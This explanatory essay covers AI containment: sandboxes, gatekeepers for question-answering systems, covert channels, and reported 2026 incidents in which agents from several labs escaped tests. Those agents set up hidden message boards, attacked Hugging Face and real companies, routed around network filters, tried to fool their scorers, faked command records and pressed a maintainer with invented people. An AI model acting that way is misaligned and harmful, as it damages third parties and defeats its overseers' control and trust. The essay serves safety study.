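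Cannell responds that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 grew up with very different ideas, yet this seems to have had little effect on whether they cared about others. He argues that a method of making AI altruistic should be at least that robust, and that developers could always put some analogue of modern technology into the simulation. The comparison helps him only if the AI's altruism works like ours. The two groups had nearly the same brains and social instincts, and it is an open question whether developers can build anything equivalent. Cannell hopes to copy the relevant instincts from the brain, but nobody yet knows how. The AI deployed in the real world would also be a new one, trained outside the simbox. The simbox would have tested its design, but on agents that grew up knowing much less.

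Byrnes would therefore use simboxes as an extra layer of protection. He wants developers to have a theory of why their AI will be safe and how it might fail, and to build the tests around those failures. He worries about developers who have no such theory and just adjust the training until the agents in the simulation behave. Cannell thinks the work will mostly be this kind of tinkering, since that is how deep learning advanced. Byrnes suspects that Cannell underrates his own plan, which already contains fairly specific ideas about what could go wrong. Byrnes seems to be right on the main point, that good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of safety if nobody knows which differences between the simulation and reality matter.

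### A sandbox for an immature system

Byrnes also makes a narrower case for sandboxes, last revised in January 2026. He expects AGI to learn much as a brain does, beginning with almost no knowledge and no settled goals. While its developers are still trying to shape what it wants, such an "infant AGI" would at best thrash around and at worst make plans against them, so it needs somewhere to learn without getting onto the internet. The sandbox only has to hold an immature system until its motives are set, after which those motives are supposed to keep it safe.

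A sandbox only helps if developers use it, so Byrnes asks for software that is very secure but also easy to use, full of features and compatible with large-scale machine learning. He has reason to care about convenience, since most of the coding agent users in Prasakis's survey didn't use a sandbox. He gives the project three stars out of five, mostly because he doesn't feel he knows enough about the subject to champion it.

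The plan leaves developers to judge when the motives are set, and they would have to do so while the system is still confined. This is difficult because, as Donald Hobson points out, good behaviour in a box may not last outside it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might eventually help.

Language models also learn things in the wrong order for a sealed training world. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of text, and only afterwards do most of the work of shaping how they behave. By then, the model has already read about networks, security flaws and sandboxes. Though its motives may still be immature, the sandbox has to be strong enough from the start to hold a system with that knowledge.

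## A question-answering system behind a gatekeeper: the harm that permitted answers can do

Developers can restrict a system's actions even when they cannot limit what it knows. The usual proposal is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A gatekeeper, either a person or a program, reads each answer and decides whether it leaves the sandbox. If the side channels are closed, the oracle can affect the world only through people who act on its answers. It might still persuade someone to release it, or do harm from inside the sandbox through answers that the gatekeeper approves.

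### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a gatekeeper could refuse to release an AI, whatever it said. He offered to test this in a private text chat. He would play the AI, a doubter would play the gatekeeper, and if the doubter had not let him out after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay him $10. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, the second time for $20, and both let him out.

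Those two games had only two agreed rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the others afterwards, but says he had already followed the ones that bind the AI player. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. He must keep talking until the time is up, but he can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one. The AI player also decides the results of any tests.

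Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for that argument. He later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

Others have played the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. To find out whether that win was luck, Tuxedage then played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost both games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's first-hand account of losing.

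This is very little evidence. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because he first chose opponents who said they could not imagine being persuaded, and later chose ones who would pay. Without transcripts, nobody can tell which arguments worked or whether a trained gatekeeper would have resisted them. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The wins show little more than that some people let him out after feeling sure they would refuse. One gatekeeper who let him out later wrote that he still supported boxing where it makes sense.

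The rules also exclude what may be the more likely failure. The AI player does not win if the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint of a machine that the AI could obviously use to get free, even though that would be enough for a real oracle to escape.

### A controlled test of persuasion

The evidence on how persuasive AI is in text is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

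The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

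The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Making the AI's replies shorter and slower made far more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When it was held to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

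The study's findings on accuracy should worry a gatekeeper most, because readers like these would not be much use for filtering out false answers. The total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

In the fourth experiment, each volunteer could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

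These volunteers were not guarding anything, had no instructions to resist, and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is also very different from getting an engineer to break a rule. The AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that fading offers little protection when a gatekeeper can make the mistake in a moment. The study still establishes that an AI no longer has to be superhuman in general to argue better by text than nearly any person a developer might put in front of it.

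It also suggests that a gatekeeper could make persuasion harder by keeping the oracle's answers short and slow. But the slowed AI still matched coached champions, who moved people by 9.7 points, so the limits would have to be much tighter to make persuasion negligible.

### Taking away the reason to influence anyone

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses and criticises various ways of controlling an oracle. According to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, its topics include physical isolation, the oracle's ability to manipulate its operators, and which questions are safe to ask. The paper also considers utility indifference, which means designing an AI's goals so that they give it no reason to cause or prevent some event, such as its own shutdown. Utility indifference changes the oracle's goals, while most of the other measures restrict what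 it can do or what people ask it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, take that second approach much further. They put the computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The AI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. By the time its output can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so gaining power there would not increase that reward.

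This works only if the AI believes it. The AI has to learn how the world works, and it might instead settle on the theory that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having someone tamper with that memory after he leaves. Both theories fit the AI's experience equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

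Cohen and colleagues therefore make the AI favour theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/10, a theory that needs five extra cells starts out 100,000 times less likely. A theory in which the outside world reacts during the episode needs memory for both the room and the world, so it should need more cells than one that covers only the room. If both theories make the same predictions, evidence won't change their relative weights.

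They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI always plans with a harmless theory from some episode onwards approaches 1. A harmless theory is one in which the AI's rewards do not depend on outside events that it caused. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. Both proofs assume that the true theory of the world is among those the AI considers. The safety proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that accurate but harmful theories need more memory than the truth. They support that last assumption only with modest evidence that successful game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments.

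The guarantee doesn't cover the AI's behaviour before that episode, although Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward. Nobody could run the algorithm, because the AI would have to consider something like every world that a computer could simulate to be sure that its list of possible worlds includes the real one. Cohen and colleagues present the algorithm as a theoretical model for later, practical designs.

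Cohen and colleagues accept that even if the design worked perfectly, the AI would have an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this dangerous, because operators who discover a faulty answer can go back in and ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal. That seems too relaxed, since a convincing but wrong medical treatment could hurt many people before anyone discovered the fault, and the volunteers in the persuasion study were very bad at noticing false claims. The design would still remove an important danger, because an oracle with no incentive to influence the outside world has no reason to choose the mistake that does the most damage.

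### Twenty yes-or-no answers

A gatekeeper can also limit how much the oracle says. Babcock and colleagues included a few yes-or-no answers among their "heavy" forms of containment. Each answer doubles the number of possible messages, so n answers allow 2ⁿ, and twenty allow

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

By comparison, a 294-word reply like those in the persuasion study has about 1,700 characters. If each character carries about one bit of information, a common estimate for English, the AI is choosing among more than 10⁵⁰⁰ messages.

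Twenty bits can't hold a blueprint or the 37 factual claims of a persuasive conversation. The oracle can only select one of about a million possible answers, and if the questions are precise, people decided beforehand what each answer means.

The limit is easy to underestimate. If the oracle can decline to answer as well as say yes or no, it has three options per question, and twenty questions allow about 3.5 billion messages (3²⁰). If it can choose in which second of a minute to reply, each answer carries almost 6 more bits, and twenty answers carry about 138 bits instead of 20. The gatekeeper should therefore release every answer at a fixed time and count silence as a "no". The total also grows with use, since a thousand sessions of twenty questions give the oracle 20,000 bits. Erasing its memory between sessions makes it harder to spread one message across them, but not impossible, because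 identical copies might follow the same plan.

Even a perfect limit on how much an oracle can say leaves it free to choose its answers. Suppose chemists use twenty yes-or-no answers to pick one of 1,048,576 numbered candidate drugs, and 1,000 of the drugs are dangerous in ways the chemists' later tests would miss. An oracle that answered at random would pick a dangerous drug about 0.1% of the time, but a hostile oracle that knew which drugs were dangerous could pick one every time with the same twenty bits.

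So short answers are safest when people can check them easily. If a large number has a prime factor below 1,048,576, twenty answers are enough to find it by repeatedly halving the range, and a single division shows whether the result is correct. A wrong answer then wastes a little of the questioner's time, whereas with the drugs the check itself fails.

### Why a bound on information does not bound the harm

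The drug example has the same structure as a problem in Schroeder de Witt's June 2026 note on strategic confinement, though his setting is Lampson's, where a service can leak a customer's data to the service's owner through the bill. Schroeder de Witt supposes that the customer can't compute the bill herself and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. She can then guarantee only that the leak is no larger than the capacity of the hidden channel in each bill multiplied by the number of bills.

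He then makes the service and the owner strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other will do. They share enough knowledge of the world to interpret a signal the same way without having arranged it, much as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. If some fact about the customer is simple and very damaging, and both can see that, they can settle on that fact without using the channel. The channel then only has to carry the answer, which may be a single bit.

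His conclusion is that a limit on leaked information supports a limit on harm only if the person relying on it also establishes at least one of the following:

- the sender is not strategic
- the sender and the receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact
- the remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, where entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

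The last condition can be very strict. If 1% of customers have a certain diagnosis, each customer's status carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so an efficient code could report the status of twelve customers in roughly one bit.

Schroeder de Witt proves no theorem, and he concedes that part of his argument is familiar, because researchers already measure information leaks by their value to an attacker as well as by the number of bits. His new point is that the communicating agents choose for themselves which fact to send. He answers the objection that this is only data compression by arguing that the danger comes from what the sender chooses to preserve. He also cites experiments in which language models settle on the same obvious choices without communicating, though some of that evidence is preliminary.

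His receiver is on the sender's side, whereas an honest gatekeeper is not. But the oracle does not need an accomplice to understand its reply, because whoever asks a question also fixes what the answer means. If the chemists ask which drug to test, they will act on the answer themselves. The condition about shared knowledge therefore does not make a question-answering system any safer. The condition about strategy still could, which is a reason to take designs like Cohen and colleagues' seriously even though they are impractical.

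The argument applies more directly when the gatekeeper is another AI. Two copies of one model share nearly everything they know, and the copy that writes the answers may find ways to signal to the copy that checks them. Schroeder de Witt thinks greater capability will favour the communicating agents over their overseer. A more capable overseer is better at finding and narrowing channels, but the agents need only a very narrow one. He offers little evidence on how the two effects compare. A developer could avoid the simplest version of the problem by using a different model, or an ordinary program, as the gatekeeper.

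### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that the gatekeeper program some writers want, one that never makes a mistake, cannot exist. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

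No procedure Harm(R, D) can always correctly decide whether running program R on input D would harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms humans if and only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every T and I.

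Alfonseca and colleagues then define containment as running a program when it is harmless and blocking it otherwise. That would require computing Harm, so they conclude that nobody can compute containment for a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program.

The proof is valid, but it does not show that any particular sandbox fails, because a gatekeeper does not have to be right about every program. It can refuse whatever it can't show to be safe. Such a gatekeeper will block some harmless programs, so it does not meet the proof's definition of containment, but it can still keep every harmful one in. A time limit helps too, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it that long.

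The proof itself assumes a working sandbox. To show that the new program does harm only if T stops, Alfonseca and colleagues need T to be harmless while it runs, and they say it is harmless because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. They prove that it is impossible to predict perfectly what a program would do once it can cause harm. A sandbox is instead meant to withhold that ability, and whether it succeeds depends on its hardware, its software and the people who read its output.

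Their own illustration also shows that a problem with no general solution can sometimes be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols before stopping as any program of its size can. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the programs with five internal states, including about 40 candidates that were still unresolved in 2016.

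Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety, and that engineers prove restricted kinds of software correct, such as train-scheduling programs. But they argue that a superintelligence would be useful only if it could run any program and take in the state of the whole world, which would put it beyond such methods. That is a practical claim, and the theorem does not support it. An oracle that factors large numbers can be useful without taking in the state of the world, and it requires little trust. They have a better case for an oracle that recommends policies or medical treatments, because the harm depends on what happens after people act on the answer, and no gatekeeper can work that out in full beforehand.

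## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

Nobody can read every command that thousands of agents run over a weekend, the way a person can read twenty yes-or-no answers. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have involved only practice targets. An OpenAI agent also reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline.

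Some agents defeated a boundary that the developer had built and tested. Others got through a misconfigured boundary or misused internet access that testers had deliberately given them. A stronger sandbox might have stopped the agents that defeated theirs, but it can't help when testers leave the internet connected.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent had its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these sandboxes should have kept the agents off the internet and, because the agents had separate tasks, apart from one another. The agents could still install software packages from an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it left off many of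 its public products' safeguards because it wanted to know what the models could do.

The agents got past the boundary by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. All the sandboxes shared that service, and the agents found they could also use it to leave each other messages. This side channel carried whole files, far more than the few bits that Lampson's tax calculator could hide in each bill.

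OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model for cybersecurity.

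The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

The attack began on 11 July. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. At first it did not know whose model was responsible. It eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI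 connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Why the agents attacked

The transcripts suggest that the agents were trying to complete their tasks rather than to be free. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

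Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. So they began studying how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal an answer key, since the agents could already work out the flags.

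The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make the check they expected, so they could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack gained them no points.

The weak point of Babcock and colleagues' 2016 Super Mario story was that their AI needed a second, unrelated flaw. OpenAI's agents found several flaws and combined them.

Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, which training then reinforced. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during the run. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That caution seems right, because OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without that reinforcement.

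Persistence also mattered, because a model that keeps trying for longer has more chances to do something its developers do not want. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longest caused most of the incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

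The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what a command had done, because agents had been practising ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. Babcock and colleagues had warned about falsified results, which in this case also made the incident harder to investigate.

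### The warnings OpenAI missed

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the package service. The staff who dealt with the crash did not know that agents had been using the service as a message board. They closed the routes they had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Closing a known route may stop malicious software with fixed behaviour, but a system trying to get out will look for another.

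The message board also makes alarms less useful. In the earlier ten-step example, an alarm with a 1% chance of catching each mistake nearly always stopped a lone system before it could make the roughly 1,000 attempts it needed. If 1,200 agents share what they learn, they need less than one attempt each on average. The alarm would end about ten of their runs, and the other agents could continue from the notes on the board. To be useful, a single alarm would have to stop every agent that can read those notes.

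OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the next one may be harder to catch. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives.

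OpenAI locked away the internal model's parameters and began building sandboxes with stronger isolation. It said in an August statement that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account of the incident on 26 August.

It also introduced a new rule, according to Fortune. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a monitor's alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

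### The training run of 20 September

The new arrangements failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was asked to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to be able to search only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that its search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent guessed which public benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer there. When that didn't work, it began testing its network access.

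OpenAI's filters blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot. The agent then found a gap in the filtering, checked that it could get an answer through it, and sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked how to get further access to the web. The agent got through partly because the people who set up the filters made a mistake and partly because it looked for a way around them.

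This incident was much smaller than July's. One agent asked a chatbot some questions, and there is no report that it broke into anything. But OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which was five times as long as the August rule allowed, if that rule applied to this alert.

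OpenAI also said that its reward signal already penalised this behaviour. In 2021, tgb had relied on this kind of penalty. Even when it works, the penalty comes after the agent has got out, so it only makes the behaviour less likely in later episodes.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had people try to break through the boundary again. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company now blocks network traffic at two separate layers and allows web requests only to approved sites.

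Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, the agents found keys that developers use to get data from the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Searching those websites was part of the agents' work, so they seem to have misused access they already had, without needing to get past a barrier. OpenAI said it expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

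### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations across six of those runs, the earliest in April.

In the tests, Claude had to find a flag inside the network of a made-up company. Irregular, a firm that builds security tests, supplied the environment. The exercise was meant to stay inside a private network, and Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular led to the network being set up wrongly, so the machines were online and Claude did not have to break through a boundary to reach the internet.

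In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's passwords and keys to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

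Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. This explanation fits the unreleased model best, since it stopped once it concluded its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. Anthropic says this fell short of how it wants Claude to behave.

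Cannell hoped that agents would be easier to contain if they didn't know about the world outside their simulation. But if the boundary is open, it is dangerous for an agent to believe falsely that there is nothing outside to reach. Here the developer told Claude this, which made real attacks look harmless to it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and identified all three incidents the next day. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, calls this pause a temporary halt in AI training, which sounds broader than what Anthropic described.

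Other developers were using the same environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, again because the environment was connected to the internet and a made-up name matched a real one. It added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other labs. A single supplier's mistake had exposed several developers, and perfectly securing their own sandboxes would not have protected them.

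### Internet access left on deliberately

AISI disclosed its own incident on the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes it as part of a growing series of incidents. Unlike Irregular, AISI had intended its agents to have internet access.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which agents based on seven models had to break into a simulated network. The agents worked in virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's own systems, but they could use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI ran the models without the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

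In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were alert.

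AISI's sandbox protected the host. No agent tried to break out of it, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. Network access was open by design, so only their instructions kept the agents within the test. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed which networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

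Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, and AISI suspects that such tasks push models towards breaking rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same thing in some runs where the prompt was correct.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within an hour. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access in these tests, and it is adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running. It will also check that tasks can be solved within the rules.

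### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in a full simulation, so no real project was at risk. The Next Web reports the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack, unasked, against targets outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

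In OpenAI's own tests, however, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to a company statement quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In its safety overview, OpenAI also says that Astra is much less likely than Sol to get round controls in realistic office tasks.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the tests measured different things. AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Astra has the skill: in another OpenAI test, it built a complete attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore come from attacks that Sol would have attempted but failed to finish. Even so, Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's. A developer deciding how strong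 a sandbox to build should probably plan for the higher figure, since testers most need to contain models that have their filters off.

### How many runs stayed inside

Most runs stayed within bounds in every one of these tests, but the share that didn't varies enormously.

| Tests | Runs | Runs that went out of bounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
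| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack.

Even at Anthropic's low figure of about one run in 23,500, a developer that ran a million tests would expect about 43 to end with its model in somebody else's systems. The review also included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and many of those may have given it no reason to try, so the figure is a poor measure of how Claude behaves once it is online and stuck.

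AISI's figures come closer to measuring that, but they are rough. With 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be between 10% and 36%. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so one run that goes wrong can lead to several more. OpenAI describes a similar case across labs, in which Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

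This effect was strong at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face quickly joined in. Some agents did refuse. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Any that read the board and left at once may be missing from the 533. But most of OpenAI's agents never used the board, so the low share of all agents that joined is weak evidence that the rest would have resisted if they had found it. These agents' sandboxes did not fail independently, unlike the 100 separate boxes in the first section's calculation.

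All of these figures also exclude incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic found its incidents up to three months after they happened, and only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with outside researchers. To estimate how often agents leave, companies would also have to log how many runs gave them the chance to do so.

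## Guillotine: hardware and a hypervisor built to hold a hostile model

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face each had their own virtual computer, but they got out through a service that all those computers shared. Fifteen months earlier, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) had proposed designing the computer itself on the assumption that the model running on it is hostile and very capable. The design removes most of what a model usually shares with the software guarding it, and adds ways to cut the cables or destroy the installation if that separation fails. *Guillotine* is a workshop paper with no prototype or measurements.

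### What an ordinary hypervisor shares with its guests

A hypervisor is the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) call virtual machines the basis of isolation in public clouds, but they consider the risks of trusting a cloud company's hypervisor substantial.

On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor and the virtual machines take turns on the same cores. The processor stops a virtual machine from reading the hypervisor's memory directly. But each core has caches, which store recently used data for quick access, and branch predictors, which predict which instructions a program will run next. These can hold traces of both the hypervisor and the virtual machine, so a virtual machine can sometimes work out what the hypervisor was doing by timing its own operations.

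A cloud company can usually accept this, because most customers only want to run their own software. Mickens and colleagues worry about a tenant that studies its surroundings to learn how to escape. Even how the hypervisor works is worth hiding from such a tenant.

### Separate cores and separate memory

Guillotine divides the cores of one machine into model cores and hypervisor cores. Each group has its own memory and caches, and no wire runs from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. The two groups share only one region of memory, where they exchange requests and results.

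A hypervisor core can inspect a model core, but not the reverse. It can pause the model core, read and change everything in its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also wipe the model core's caches, where the model might otherwise store information for later use. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had similarly asked for containers that would stop an AI from storing information between tests.

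The hypervisor also locks the model's memory so that the model cannot add or change executable code. This is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself into something more capable, but it would do less to restrict a coding agent. When a language model writes a Python script, the script is text that an interpreter already on the machine can run without creating new executable memory. Removing the interpreter would also remove much of what makes the agent useful.

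Mickens and colleagues say much less about graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in a large model. Guillotine treats them as outside devices, so the model can reach them only through a hypervisor core.

### One request, from the model to a database

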